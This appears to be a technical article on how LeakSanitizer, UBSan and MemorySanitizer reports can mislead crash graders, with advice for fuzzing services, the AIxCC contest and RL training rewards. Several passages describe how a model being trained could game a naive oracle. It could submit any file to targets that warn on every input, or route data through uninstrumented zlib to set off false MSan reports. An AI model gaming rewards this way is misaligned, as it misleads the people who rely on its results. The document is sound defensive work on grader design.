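LeakSanitizer (LSan) can report a leak that did not happen if it misses the only pointer to a heap block. Some programs store extra information in a pointer's unused bits, so the stored value no longer looks like a heap address. LSan supports one such scheme, in Apple's Objective-C runtime, but it can't recognise every project's own. It also doesn't automatically scan memory that a program got directly from the operating system for a custom memory pool, so it misses pointers stored there. Developers can prevent these false reports by calling `__lsan_register_root_region` on the pool, or `__lsan_ignore_object` on a block with a disguised pointer.

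If LSan can't suspend a running thread, it may miss pointers that only that thread holds. The source file *lsan_common.cpp* (on codebrowser.dev) contains a warning for this case, which ends "False leaks are possible." A grader can search the output for that sentence and discard the report if it appears.

It is worse for a training run when LSan fails completely. On Linux, LSan suspends threads through `ptrace`, the system call that debuggers use. If the program is already running under a debugger, or the container blocks `ptrace`, LSan can print "LeakSanitizer has encountered a fatal error" and end the process with its usual failure code. An oracle that checks the exit code then counts every input, even an empty file, as a success. Running a harmless input in the training container reveals the problem.

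Many command-line tools never free their main data structures, because the operating system reclaims all memory when the process ends. LSan does not report this data if a global variable still points to it. If the only pointer was a local variable in a function that has returned, LSan may report the whole structure. The report is accurate but has no security value in a tool that handles one file and exits.

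**Harnesses that don't clean up.** Suppose the toy parser's library also had a function `read_tag`, whose documentation tells the caller to free the result. This harness ignores that instruction:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    if (size >= 5) read_tag(data);     /* result never freed */
    return 0;
}
```

Any input of five bytes or more now causes a leak. The library made the allocation, so the stack trace lists `read_tag` above the harness, and a crash signature built from the top function names attributes the leak to the library.

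Language models make this kind of mistake when they write harnesses. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model-written harness for BIND's DNS message parser. The model didn't have the code for setting up BIND's buffer type, so it invented a function that allocated a buffer with `malloc`. The harness then called two outdated clean-up functions, which caused compilation errors. The published listing shows no call that frees the buffer, so fixing only the compilation errors could have left a harness that leaked on every input.

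An ordinary valid file is a good control. If it produces a leak with the same allocation trace, the leak is not specific to the PoC, and someone should check whether the harness or the library was supposed to free the memory. A rule such as `leak:read_tag` can then suppress the known leak in LSan. These rules need care because they match any part of a name anywhere in the trace. In MaskRay's example, `leak:main` hides every leak in the program because all the allocations happen in functions that `main` called.

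### Does the leak grow?

A real leak becomes a denial of service if an attacker can repeat it in a process that keeps running. The time until memory runs out is

t = M / (s × r)

where *M* is the available memory, *s* is the memory lost per request and *r* is the number of requests per second. A server that loses 4 KB per request and handles 1,000 requests a second loses about 4.1 MB every second. It fills 16 GB in 70 minutes. At 10 requests a second, the same leak takes almost five days, so a nightly restart would hide it.

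| Lost per request | Lost per second at 1,000 requests/s | Time to fill 2 GB | Time to fill 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 32 KB | 19 hours | 6 days |
| 4 KB | 4.1 MB | 9 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 1 MB | 1 GB | 2 seconds | 16 seconds |

The first row is the toy parser's seven-byte leak. LSan reports the seven bytes the program requested, but the standard allocator on 64-bit Linux uses at least 32 bytes for any block.

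The last row would be most attractive to an attacker, especially if a short request could cause the loss. Some parsers allocate as much memory as a length field in the input specifies, so a 100-byte message might leak a megabyte. The loss is real only if the program writes to that memory, because Linux normally doesn't assign physical memory to a large block until the program uses it.

A short program can measure the growth by parsing the same file many times in one process:

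```c
/* grow.c: parse a file n times, then print peak memory use */
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stdio.h>
#include <stdlib.h>
#include <sys/resource.h>

void parse(const uint8_t *p, size_t len);

int main(int argc, char **argv)
{
    static uint8_t buf[65536];
    FILE *f = fopen(argv[1], "rb");
    size_t len = fread(buf, 1, sizeof buf, f);
    for (long i = atol(argv[2]); i > 0; i--)
        parse(buf, len);
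    struct rusage ru;
    getrusage(RUSAGE_SELF, &ru);
    fprintf(stderr, "%ld KB\n", ru.ru_maxrss);
}
```

```sh
clang -O2 -DNDEBUG grow.c parser.c -lsum -o grow
printf 'Lzzzz' > l.bin
./grow l.bin 1000000 > /dev/null
./grow l.bin 2000000 > /dev/null
```

The second run should use about 32 MB more than the first. A one-time allocation would not add to this difference, but a cache with no size limit would, even though LSan can't detect it. The build should not include ASan, because it delays the reuse of freed memory and so makes healthy programs appear to grow.

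This program calls the parser directly, so, like any harness, it might fail to free something that a real caller would free, and memory would then grow as steadily as with a real leak. Some servers also give each connection its own memory pool and release the whole pool when the connection closes, or restart a worker process after a fixed number of requests. With a restart every 10,000 requests, the 4 KB leak never exceeds 41 MB. A grader should repeat the test on the real server, if the task includes one, before giving credit for denial of service. Inputs that exhaust memory or time in a single run are a different kind of easy-to-find crash and need their own limits.

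### What UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks

UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) is a collection of small checks that a team can turn on separately. The option `-fsanitize=undefined` enables most of them. The problems these checks report range from a wrong number to an out-of-bounds access.

| Area | What triggers a report | When it may matter for security |
|---|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | Signed overflow, division by zero, a shift by too many bits | The result becomes a size, index or loop limit, or the division kills a shared server |
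| Conversions | A floating-point value too large for the integer type | The result becomes a size or index |
| Array bounds | An index outside an array of known size | The access is usually a memory error itself |
| Pointers | A null or misaligned pointer, or pointer arithmetic that overflows | The program crashes or accesses the wrong memory |
| Types and values | A `bool` that is neither true nor false, or a call through a function pointer of the wrong type | The value may come from uninitialised or corrupted memory |
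| Control flow | Code marked unreachable, or a C++ function that ends without returning its value | The program may continue into unrelated code |

Bounds reports deserve more credit than the rest because they can reveal memory errors that ASan misses. On the input `Azzzz`, for example, UBSan compares the index, 74, with the size of the toy parser's ten-byte table and reports the error wherever the read lands. It can also detect an index that runs from an array into the next field of the same structure, which ASan treats as valid memory.

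The set of checks that `-fsanitize=undefined` enables has changed over time. MaskRay's *All about UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* (2023) lists `vptr`, which detects C++ objects of the wrong type, among the checks enabled at the time. LLVM's current documentation excludes `vptr` from those checks. Two teams using the same command with different compiler versions may therefore reward different bugs.

### The same input, with and without a crash

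A program normally continues after a UBSan message, so the message doesn't change its exit code. The build option `-fno-sanitize-recover` makes the program print the message and exit when a check fails, while `-fsanitize-trap` makes it trap without printing. A team can choose a different behaviour for each check. One of LLVM's examples continues after a signed overflow, exits after the use of a null pointer and traps on a misaligned pointer.

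The table shows what the toy parser does on x86-64 Linux with the arithmetic input, which adds 1 to the largest `int`.

| Setting | UBSan message | Exit status |
|---|---|---|
| No UBSan | none | 0 |
| `-fsanitize=undefined` | yes | 0 |
| The same, run with `UBSAN_OPTIONS=halt_on_error=1` | yes | 1 |
| `-fsanitize=undefined -fno-sanitize-recover=all` | yes | 1 |
| `-fsanitize=undefined -fsanitize-trap=undefined` | none | 132 (SIGILL) |

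The bug and its consequences for users are the same in all five rows. An oracle that checks only exit codes counts the last three as crashes, while one that searches for `runtime error` counts the middle three.

A build with `-fno-sanitize-recover` ends the program at the first failed check. It can't use a suppression file, because UBSan can suppress known reports at run time only for checks that let the program continue. Stopping there can also hide a more serious error later in the same run. UBSan prints a stack trace only with `print_stacktrace=1`, so by default a grader can build a crash signature only from the file, line and column.

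### Warnings about permitted code

The C and C++ standards guarantee that unsigned arithmetic wraps around, so adding 1 to the largest 32-bit unsigned value gives 0. The `unsigned-integer-overflow` check reports this anyway. It isn't part of `-fsanitize=undefined`, but a team can enable it by name or through the broader `-fsanitize=integer` group.

LLVM lists common code patterns that set off this check without any mistake by the programmer. The expression `-1UL` is a normal way to write the largest `unsigned long`. A loop that starts with `while (count--)` wraps the counter on its last test. The third pattern is a safety check:

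```c
if (base + offset < base) return ERROR;
```

With unsigned values, this line correctly detects when the addition wraps around. An input that the program safely rejects here would still produce a warning, and a naive oracle would reward it. The option `-fsanitize-undefined-ignore-overflow-pattern=all` turns off the reports for all three patterns.

With signed values, the same line is dangerous because the compiler may assume that signed addition never overflows, conclude that a non-negative `offset` can never make the sum smaller than `base`, and delete the check. According to LLVM's documentation, suppressing the report doesn't prevent this optimisation. Compiling with `-fwrapv` prevents it by making signed arithmetic wrap as well. UBSan still reports signed overflow under `-fwrapv`, so in projects that use this option the warning can describe behaviour that the compiler has defined.

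### From an overflow to a heap overflow

The toy parser's `N` command prints the overflowed number and discards it. Suppose the parser also had a `T` command, which reads a table of 16-byte records:

```c
case 'T': {                        /* table of 16-byte records */
    int n;
    memcpy(&n, p + 1, sizeof n);
    if (n < 1 || len < 21) break;
    char *t = malloc(n * 16);      /* n * 16 can overflow */
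    if (!t) break;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < (size_t)n && 21 + 16 * i <= len; i++)
        memcpy(t + 16 * i, p + 5 + 16 * i, 16);
    printf("%.16s\n", t);
    free(t);
    break;
}
```

The allocated block can be too small even though the loop never copies more records than the file declares or contains. If the file declares 268,435,457 records, multiplying by the 16-byte record size gives 4,294,967,312, which is 2<sup>32</sup> + 16. A 32-bit `int` keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which leaves 16, so the parser allocates room for one record and then copies as many as the file contains. If the file contains three, the last 32 bytes land past the end of the block, and the attacker chooses their content.

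UBSan describes both commands' mistakes as `signed integer overflow`. A build with ASan and UBSan together separates them, provided that UBSan lets the program continue:

```sh
clang -g -O0 -DNDEBUG -fsanitize=address,undefined \
    main.c parser.c -lsum -o both
export ASAN_OPTIONS=detect_leaks=0:allocator_may_return_null=1
printf 'N\377\377\377\177' > n.bin
{ printf 'T\001\000\000\020'; printf '%048d' 0; } > t.bin

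./both n.bin; echo $?    # overflow warning, then 0
./both t.bin; echo $?    # overflow warning, heap-buffer-overflow, then 1
UBSAN_OPTIONS=halt_on_error=1 ./both t.bin; echo $?
                         # overflow warning only, then 1
```

In the last run, the program stops before it reaches the heap overflow. A grader that halts on UBSan warnings would therefore get the same error type and exit code for the harmless input and the dangerous one.

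The option `allocator_may_return_null=1` removes another misleading crash. If the file declares 134,217,728 records, the product overflows to a negative number, which becomes an enormous size when passed to `malloc`. In the release build, `malloc` returns a null pointer and the parser stops safely. By default, ASan ends the program with an `allocation-size-too-big` error, but with this option it also returns a null pointer.

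That input exits normally in the replay although it triggers the same faulty multiplication as `t.bin`. A clean replay shows only that one value did no damage, so someone still has to follow the value through the code. If the value only reaches a log message or a displayed number, the warning matters little for security. If it determines an allocation size, an array index, a loop limit or a pointer offset, a different input may cause a memory error. As with a failed assertion, the model can use the replay result to search for that input.

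The replay also needs a second build, with ASan alone and the project's release optimisation level. UBSan's checks prevent the compiler from assuming that signed overflow never happens, so the combined build can keep a safety check that the compiler removes from the release build. The release build can also lack a memory error that the combined build has. Because the overflow is undefined, an optimising compiler may do the multiplication in the `T` command in 64 bits, and the program would then request the full 4 GB and avoid the heap overflow. A memory error in either build is good evidence of a bug worth fixing, but the release-level build better represents what an attacker would face.

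If `n` were an unsigned 32-bit integer, the multiplication would wrap to 16 by definition, so the default UBSan checks would print nothing, but the heap overflow would still occur. Programs usually store sizes in unsigned types, so the default checks miss many dangerous overflows like this one while reporting harmless signed ones. ASan detects the resulting memory error whether `n` is signed or unsigned.

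### How often the warnings matter

Some programs trigger a UBSan warning on every run. In *CombiSan*, Marini, Gorter and colleagues built a tool that combines the checks of ASan, MSan and UBSan. When they tested Ghostscript, which processes PostScript and PDF files, every input produced a warning because the type of a function pointer differed slightly from that of the function it called. OpenSSL and libxml2 had similar warnings in code that ran every time. With a naive oracle, a model could earn the full reward on these targets by submitting any file. Running an ordinary valid file as a control, which exposes leaky harnesses, also catches these warnings.

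Developers leave some of the warnings in place on purpose. Marini and colleagues found one project that knowingly allowed certain integer overflows because similar software did the same. But in *Some fuzzer workarounds*, Wielaard (2022) described the UBSan reports for elfutils (a set of tools for Linux program files) as reasonable and had already written a fix for a misaligned address. Such reports can be useful to developers, but a misaligned access often works normally on x86 processors, and a fix doesn't mean that an attacker could have used the bug.

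Reliable figures for the share of UBSan warnings or leak reports that prove security-relevant are hard to find. Marini and colleagues found 81 new bugs in ten programs, which the developers confirmed. Thirteen were undefined behaviour of the kind UBSan reports, compared with 17 invalid memory accesses and 38 uses of uninitialised memory. The paper doesn't report how many of the 13 had security consequences, but it describes the memory-related classes as generally the most critical and says that the others may still be relevant to security.

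Without such a figure, a team can't use an average value to justify a fixed reward for every warning. It could measure the share on its own targets by replaying a sample of warnings and having an expert trace the values in those that exit normally. Until then, it is safer to give no reward for an arithmetic warning or a leak alone, and to give credit when a replay produces a memory error or the growth test shows a realistic denial of service. Bounds reports are the main exception, since a clean ASan replay doesn't rule out an invalid access.

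## MemorySanitizer reports from uninstrumented code

MemorySanitizer (MSan), which looks for uses of uninitialized memory, can report an error that never happened, whereas leaks, failed assertions and arithmetic overflows are real faults. The usual cause of these false reports is uninstrumented code (code compiled without MSan's checks), such as the library that the toy parser calls on the input `Szzzz`.

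### How MSan tracks memory

MSan gives every bit of program memory a matching shadow bit, which is 0 if the program has initialized that bit and 1 if it has not. When the program allocates a heap block or enters a function with local variables, MSan sets the shadow bits of the new memory to 1. When the program stores a constant there, MSan sets the shadow bits for the stored value to 0. When the program copies a value, MSan copies its shadow bits too.

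Copying unset memory is normal, so MSan doesn't report it. For example, compilers leave padding between the fields of a structure, and programs copy the whole structure. Libraries also read more bytes than they need, because wide reads are faster. *QMSan*, a 2025 paper by Marini, D'Elia and colleagues on an alternative to MSan, counted 151 such reads by the C library in one run of `ls`. MSan reports an unset value when it decides a branch, serves as an address, or goes to a system call or an output function. According to LLVM's documentation, it also reports unset values that a function receives or returns, unless a build option turns this check off.

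The program may calculate with a value before using it, so MSan has a rule for each operation. Here `sa` and `sb` are the shadow bits of `a` and `b`, and `s` is the shadow of the result:

```
a & b     s = (sa & sb) | (a & sb) | (sa & b)
a | b     s = (sa & sb) | (~a & sb) | (sa & ~b)
a ^ b     s = sa | sb
a << b    s = sa << b     (all ones if b has an unset bit)
a + b     s = sa | sb     (approximate)
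```

Under the first rule, a known 0 in either operand makes the result bit known, because 0 AND anything is 0. If a program has initialized only the lowest bit of a byte `f`, the shadow of `f` is `11111110`. The shadow of `f & 1` is then `00000000`, so the program can safely branch on `f & 1`. The shadow of `f & 2` is `00000010`, so a branch on `f & 2` produces a report. The rule for addition ignores carries into higher bits, which makes it faster but can cause MSan to miss some errors.

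### A write that MSan can't record

On the input `Szzzz`, the toy parser asks the outside library for a checksum and then tests it:

1. `parse` declares the variable `sum`, and MSan sets its 32 shadow bits to 1.
2. `parse` passes the address of `sum` to `lib_sum`. The address itself is initialised, so MSan reports nothing.
3. `lib_sum` stores the checksum, say 488, in `sum`. The library contains no instructions for updating shadow memory, so the 32 shadow bits stay at 1.
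4. `parse` evaluates `sum == 0`. MSan finds 32 ones, prints `use-of-uninitialized-value` and ends the process.

Uninstrumented code can also hide real errors. If `parse` set `sum` to 0 before the call, the shadow bits for `sum` would be 0. A faulty library could then copy uninitialised data into `sum`, and MSan would still treat `sum` as initialised.

ASan handles uninstrumented code much better than MSan because it tracks whether memory is accessible, not whether the program has initialized it. Accessibility mostly changes when the program allocates or frees memory, and ASan intercepts heap allocation for the whole process, so an ordinary write by an uninstrumented library leaves ASan's records correct. ASan doesn't check most of that library's memory accesses, so it can miss an overflow there. Sharing C++ containers between instrumented and uninstrumented code is one known cause of false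 reports, which the grader can prevent by setting `detect_container_overflow=0`.

The uninstrumented code can be the fuzzer. When one function calls another, the code MSan adds to the caller writes the arguments' shadow bits, which mark uninitialized data, to a separate area where the called function reads them. libFuzzer did not do this when it called a harness, so the harness read whatever shadow bits an earlier call had left there. An LLVM regression test reproduces the problem with a harness that passes two uninitialized integers to a function that ignores them. On the next input, MSan applied the leftover shadow bits to the harness's own arguments and reported the harmless check `Size == 0`.

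The developer morehouse (2019), in *[libFuzzer] Unpoison parameters before calling user callback*, fixed this by clearing the marks before each call. The same mistake occurred where libFuzzer calls user-written code that generates inputs, and morehouse (2021), in *[libFuzzer] Fix MSan false positives with custom mutators*, fixed it there. Such a report depends on an earlier call, so the saved input may not reproduce it in a new process.

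### Projects that leave MSan off

OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for fuzzing open-source software, recommends MSan but doesn't enable it by default. OSS-Fuzz's *Setting up a new project* explains that uninstrumented system libraries are likely to cause false reports. According to Marini and D'Elia, the maintainers turned MSan off for 72 projects when the service moved to a newer version of Ubuntu in 2021. One of the changes, OSS-Fuzz's *[Ubuntu upgrade] Disable MSAN in projects that will have false positives*, turned it off for libpng, systemd, the Python interpreter and other projects.

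In the 2025 paper, Marini and colleagues found MSan support in 210 of the 528 C and C++ projects on OSS-Fuzz. Their later paper, *CombiSan*, reports 218 of 547, or 40%, compared with 77% for ASan and 57% for UBSan. These figures show how many projects use MSan but don't measure how many of its reports are false. MSan helped find more than 289 uses of uninitialized memory on OSS-Fuzz in 18 months.

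An uninstrumented library doesn't cause false MSan reports if the program never calls it. OSS-Fuzz's *[systemd] turn MSAn on* restored MSan for systemd because the harnesses apparently didn't use the uninstrumented libraries at run time.

### The elfutils reports

In March 2022, Korczynski (2022) expanded the OSS-Fuzz harnesses for elfutils. The new harnesses called zlib, a widely used compression library, but the build linked a copy of zlib without MSan's checks. Reports soon reached the project's mailing list. One of them (OSS-Fuzz, 2022) placed the supposed error in `zlib_fail`, called by the decompression function `__libdw_gunzip`, and traced the unset value to `code`, a local variable in `__libdw_gunzip`. As with `lib_sum`, it appears that elfutils declared the variable, zlib filled it in, and elfutils then tested it.

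The elfutils maintainer, Mark Wielaard, replayed the OSS-Fuzz reports with a small program that read one file at a time. He found and fixed some real bugs this way, but the MSan reports all looked wrong. Two days later, he wrote, "I really believe all the issues reported by MSAN are bogus."

Evgeny Vereshchagin, another developer, was more cautious at first. He told Wielaard that he would examine any reports that remained once the harnesses used an instrumented zlib. After fuzzing with the corrected build for a few hours, he said that MSan had found nothing. A few hours of fuzzing can't prove that every original report was false, but Vereshchagin attributed three issues to the missing checks in zlib in his fix. Wielaard concluded that developers have to "rebuild the world" for MSan to work.

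One build mistake produced at least three separate issues, so counting distinct crash signatures would not have exposed it. Teams that turn old OSS-Fuzz reports into training tasks should also check that the fix changed the program's code, because rebuilding zlib made these reports disappear without fixing anything in elfutils.

### What a model could learn from false reports

The stack trace shows that the harness opened the input file, recognised it as compressed and passed it to zlib, which failed to decompress it. A file with a valid gzip header followed by junk would probably have been enough to trigger the report. With a naive oracle, a model could earn the full reward this way without finding any mistake in elfutils.

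The trick would also work on other targets, since many programs use zlib. A model could learn to look for compressed sections, embedded images or anything else that sends data through an outside library, and then make the program test the result. It could learn this without learning that the library lacks MSan's checks, because training reinforces whatever the successful attempts have in common.

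The effect depends on how many attempts reach the library. If every attempt in a group reaches it, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. If only some do, training favours them over the rest, even if the rest were searching sensibly for a real bug. This is an inference from how the reports and the training method work, since neither QMSan's evaluation nor CombiSan's involved training a model.

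### Preventing false reports in the build

The most reliable remedy is to compile every dependency with MSan. LLVM's developers did this for Clang itself, using an instrumented C++ standard library. This can take considerable work. In 2023, Leoshkevich proposed an MSan build for elfutils that had to drop two linker settings and the compiler option `_FORTIFY_SOURCE`, which replaces common C library functions with safer variants. It also skipped a few tests that took more than five minutes. Assembly code that writes to memory may need to be replaced with C. The instrumented program typically runs three times slower and uses twice the memory.

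Few teams instrument the C library, because MSan has interceptors for the library's most common functions. An interceptor calls the real function and then updates the shadow bits to match what that function wrote. Marini and D'Elia's team counted 106 interceptors specific to MSan and 601 that it shares with other sanitizers. These interceptors don't cover a library such as `lib_sum`, which MSan's developers have never seen.

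For a few calls, a developer can update the shadow bits by hand:

```c
#include <sanitizer/msan_interface.h>

lib_sum(p + 1, len - 1, &sum);
__msan_unpoison(&sum, sizeof sum);   /* mark sum as set */
```

libFuzzer's fix works the same way. The code from LLVM calls `__msan_unpoison_param(2)` to clear the marks on the harness's two arguments. The risk is that `__msan_unpoison` marks the variable as set whether or not the library wrote to it. If `lib_sum` returned early on some inputs without storing a checksum, the parser would branch on unset memory and MSan would no longer report it.

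### Filtering false reports with QMSan and CombiSan

QMSan and CombiSan are designed to work when some code lacks MSan's checks. Both use a fast check to find suspicious reads and a slower one to reject the harmless ones.

QMSan needs no source code. It runs compiled programs in QEMU, which translates machine code as the program executes, so it can add checks to libraries too. It starts with a fast check that tracks only memory reads and writes, and records every read of apparently uninitialised memory without following what the program does with the value. After the run, QMSan compares these reads with a list of earlier false alarms. It recognises repeats by the address of the instruction, the function calls that led to it and the previous suspicious read. If it finds a new one, it reruns the input with full tracking, which is slower, then either reports a bug or adds the read to the list.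 In tests on eight programs, at most about one run in 5,800 needed full tracking.

CombiSan's combined build keeps two shadow bits for each byte of memory. One records whether the program may access the byte, and the other records whether the program has written a value to it. The compiler adds checks of these bits to the target but not to its libraries. CombiSan sends new suspicious reads to Valgrind, a tool that checks ordinary compiled programs for memory errors while they run. Valgrind replays the input on a separate build without sanitizers and also tracks the data through the libraries.

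| | MSan | QMSan | CombiSan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs source code for | the program and its libraries | nothing | the program |
| New uses of unset memory found | – | 44 in 13 of 15 programs | 38 in 7 of 10 programs |
| False reports left after filtering | no filtering | none observed | none observed |
| Slowdown in the QMSan tests | 2.4× | 3.8× | – |
| Slowdown in the CombiSan tests | 4.1× | – | 4.7×, including the ASan and UBSan checks |

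The two teams measured speed on the same eight programs but ran the fuzzer in different modes, so the slowdowns are comparable only within a row. CombiSan's advantage is needing only one run per input. Running a build with ASan and UBSan and then one with MSan takes 7.9 times the normal running time in total.

The software's developers confirmed the bugs that both teams reported, which is good evidence that the filters remove false reports. Both tools can still miss real errors. The filter may ignore a real bug that too closely resembles an earlier false alarm. CombiSan also treats heap blocks allocated by uninstrumented libraries as initialised, and its shadow memory isn't safe for multithreaded programs.

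A grader can check every MSan report with Valgrind, without first comparing it to a list of earlier false alarms. The list saves time when a fuzzer runs tens of millions of inputs a day, but a grader checks perhaps one PoC per attempt. Valgrind typically slows a program by 10 to 20 times, so a one-second run would take 10 to 20 seconds. Using the list could also make the reward for one input depend on which inputs came before it.

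### Confirming a report

To test the procedure, suppose the toy parser also had a command that contains a real error:

```c
case 'R': {                        /* 16-byte reply */
    char *r = malloc(16);
    if (!r) break;
    memcpy(r, p + 1, 4);           /* sets only 4 bytes */
    fwrite(r, 1, 16, stdout);
    free(r);
    break;
}
```

MSan reports both `Szzzz` and `Rzzzz`. A grader can separate them as follows:

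1. Run a valid file that uses the same library. For elfutils, this would be a correctly compressed file, since an empty one would never reach zlib. If the same report appears, suspect the build.
2. Repeat the PoC in a build with MSan alone and the option `-fsanitize-memory-track-origins`. The report then shows where the program allocated the memory, where it copied the unset value and where it used it. Leave UBSan out, because it can interfere with MSan's tracking. In an example from the CombiSan paper, MSan detects the faulty branch `if (uninit + 1)` on its own but misses it when UBSan is also enabled.
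3. Find out whether an uninstrumented library could have written to that memory between the allocation and the use. Running `nm -D` on an instrumented shared library normally lists symbols that begin with `__msan_`.
4. Run the PoC under Valgrind in a build without sanitizers. Count the MSan report as confirmed if Valgrind also reports an unset value from the same source.
5. If Valgrind finds nothing, compile the suspect library with MSan and try again. Give no reward if the report disappears, and have a person examine any that remain.

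```sh
clang -g -O1 main.c parser.c -lsum -o plain
printf 'Szzzz' > s.bin
printf 'Rzzzz' > r.bin
valgrind -q --error-exitcode=99 ./plain s.bin > /dev/null; echo $?   # 0
valgrind -q --error-exitcode=99 ./plain r.bin > /dev/null; echo $?   # 99
```

Valgrind detects the library's write to `sum`, so it does not report the branch that MSan reported. For `r.bin`, it reports that the program passed uninitialised bytes to the system call `write`. The grader must check this message as well as the exit code, because Valgrind also returns 99 for other memory errors. The low optimisation level matters because heavy optimisation can cause false reports in Valgrind or remove the faulty operation.

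Some evidence supports using Valgrind to check these reports. Marini and D'Elia's team replayed 100,000 inputs for each of their test programs in Valgrind, Dr. Memory and QMSan's slower check. All three found the same errors, except that Dr. Memory also gave a false report on every run of one image converter. The tools use similar methods, however, so they could all miss the same errors.

The grader should also run a confirmed PoC under ASan. MSan marks freed memory as uninitialised, so it can report a use-after-free as a use of an uninitialised value. In CombiSan's evaluation, eight of the distinct crashes that MSan reported on replayed inputs were invalid memory accesses. If ASan reports an error at the same place, the grader should count one bug and use ASan's crash signature.

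### When unset memory helps an attacker

The most direct danger is that an attacker receives the contents of the unset memory. Reused memory can still contain a password, an encryption key, part of another user's request, or addresses that help an attacker get past the program's defences. If a server sent the output of the `R` command to a client, each reply would reveal 12 bytes of old heap memory. Some bounty programmes pay for such disclosures. An attacker may also be able to choose the leftover contents through an earlier request. If the program then uses them as a pointer or a length, it can corrupt memory.

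A grader can test for disclosure by filling new heap memory with two different values and comparing the outputs. On Linux with the GNU C Library:

```sh
T=glibc.malloc.tcache_count=0:glibc.malloc.perturb
GLIBC_TUNABLES=$T=1 ./plain r.bin > out1
GLIBC_TUNABLES=$T=2 ./plain r.bin > out2
cmp out1 out2      # the files differ from byte 5 onwards
```

The first four bytes come from the input, and the other 12 change with the fill value. The output for `s.bin` stays the same. For local variables, the team can compare builds with `-ftrivial-auto-var-init=zero` and `-ftrivial-auto-var-init=pattern`. Some projects ship with the `zero` option, which clears local variables so old stack data can't leak through them. The grader should also run each setting twice, because timestamps and random numbers can change the output.

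The bugs QMSan found varied widely in importance. The multimedia framework gpac set a buffer's size from a number in the file's header. If that number was larger than the file's size, part of the buffer stayed uninitialized, and gpac passed the whole buffer to a decompression routine. OpenSC and NVIDIA's tools account for 17 of the 44 findings, and four CVEs cover bugs in them. In the archive program RAR, one bug could cause a denial of service, while another could only produce a corrupt file that RAR would delete after a failed checksum.

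RAR also used an unset key when it checked an archive's authentication code. RAR's developer concluded that this apparently serious mistake made a forged archive no more likely to pass, and Marini and D'Elia's team agreed. Neither Valgrind nor the comparison of outputs could have shown this, so someone still needs to read the code when a confirmed report involves a value that affects only a branch.

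## What fuzzing services, contests, benchmarks and training runs count

Existing graders rarely rebuild a program without its assertions, measure whether a leak grows or check a MemorySanitizer report in Valgrind. Most apply a simpler rule to the original crash. The rules differ because a fuzzing service helps developers decide what to fix first, a contest has to rank teams, and a training run needs a reward that comes out the same each time.

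### How fuzzing services sort crashes

ClusterFuzz, which also powers OSS-Fuzz, records both harmless-looking crashes and dangerous ones, and sets their severity mainly by crash type. Google's documentation lists buffer overflows, uses of freed memory, double frees and bad casts as crash types that may indicate security vulnerabilities. It lists null dereferences, timeouts, running out of memory, stack overflows and failed assertions separately. The stack overflows in this second list usually happen when a program nests its function calls too deeply and runs out of stack. They are different from stack buffer overflows, which go past the end of a local array.

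Severity also depends on where the crash happens. Taylor (2019), in *Episode 9*, tells Chrome developers that a use of freed heap memory normally gets high severity, but becomes critical in the main browser process because no sandbox limits the damage there. In an example from Chromium's *Security Shepherd ClusterFuzz instructions*, ClusterFuzz might automatically rate a crash as critical, but a reviewer may lower the rating to high because an attacker would first have to take over another of the browser's processes.

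A sanitizer's settings partly determine what gets counted. The sample command in Chromium's *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz* turns off leak detection, so leaks produce no report. It also turns off the container check, which can cause false reports when only part of a program is built with ASan, and lets oversized allocations return a null pointer. It keeps reports for deliberate aborts turned on. A team that copies these options into a training environment also adopts part of a rule for what to count, perhaps without noticing.

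CASR, an open-source tool for sorting crashes, has three severity classes: exploitable, probably exploitable and not exploitable. It classes an out-of-bounds heap write as exploitable, but an out-of-bounds heap read or an ordinary SIGABRT as not exploitable. These classes are a reasonable guide to which crashes could let an attacker run code, but they would make a poor reward on their own because out-of-bounds reads can also be serious. One caused Heartbleed, the 2014 OpenSSL flaw that exposed servers' private keys.

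Any rule based on crash type alone has this weakness, and it would also give no credit for the failed debug checks in V8 that Google has paid thousands of dollars for. Developers can tolerate such mistakes because they use the label only to decide what to look at first, and someone can change it later. In training, the model's weights change soon after the grader returns its score, before anyone can correct the label.

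### AIxCC's broader definition of a crash

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch bugs in open-source C and Java programs without human help. The organisers planted most of the bugs. They greatly loosened their rules for which crashes earned points between the semifinal and the final.

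DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) required an input to trigger one of the contest's own sanitizers, which the organisers based on ASan, MSan, UBSan, two memory checkers for the Linux kernel and Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java. The team also had to name the sanitizer that would report the bug and the commit that introduced it. Naming the wrong sanitizer earned no points for the discovery, so a system that triggered a crash by chance, without identifying its cause, would often have scored nothing.

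The semifinal gave every bug the same base value but rewarded variety through a multiplier:

D = 1 + log(1 + d) / (2 log(1 + n)) + log(1 + p) / (2 log(1 + n))

Here *n* is the number of weakness classes in the contest, *d* is the number of classes in which the team found a bug, and *p* is the number in which it patched one. With seven classes, finding bugs in only one of them adds 0.17 to the multiplier, and finding bugs in all seven adds 0.5. Finding more bugs in a class where the team has already found one adds nothing. This discourages a system from collecting one easy kind of crash, without anyone having to rank the classes by severity.

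DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) no longer required a sanitizer to cause the crash, so a failed assertion could score as much as a heap overflow. It defined a vulnerability as a flaw that allows a crash through one of the supplied harnesses, and excluded crashes that showed a problem only in the harness. A new crash earned 2 points at the start of a challenge, falling steadily to 1 point at the deadline.

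The final also penalised inaccurate submissions by multiplying a team's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)<sup>4</sup>, where *r* is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number counted as accurate or inaccurate. The loss was 0.01% at 90% accuracy, about 6% at 50%, and about 13% at 40%. A crash that the organisers could not reproduce lowered *r*. Duplicates and reproducible crashes in the harness earned nothing but did not lower it. The penalty therefore discouraged unreliable claims but gave teams no reason to avoid crashes of little security value.

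This broad rule was less risky in AIxCC than it would be in ordinary training, because the organisers had chosen most of what there was to find. It also suited a contest about helping developers, in which a patch was worth up to 6 points, three times as much as a crash. But accepting more kinds of failure caused practical problems, which *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes in its analysis of the final.

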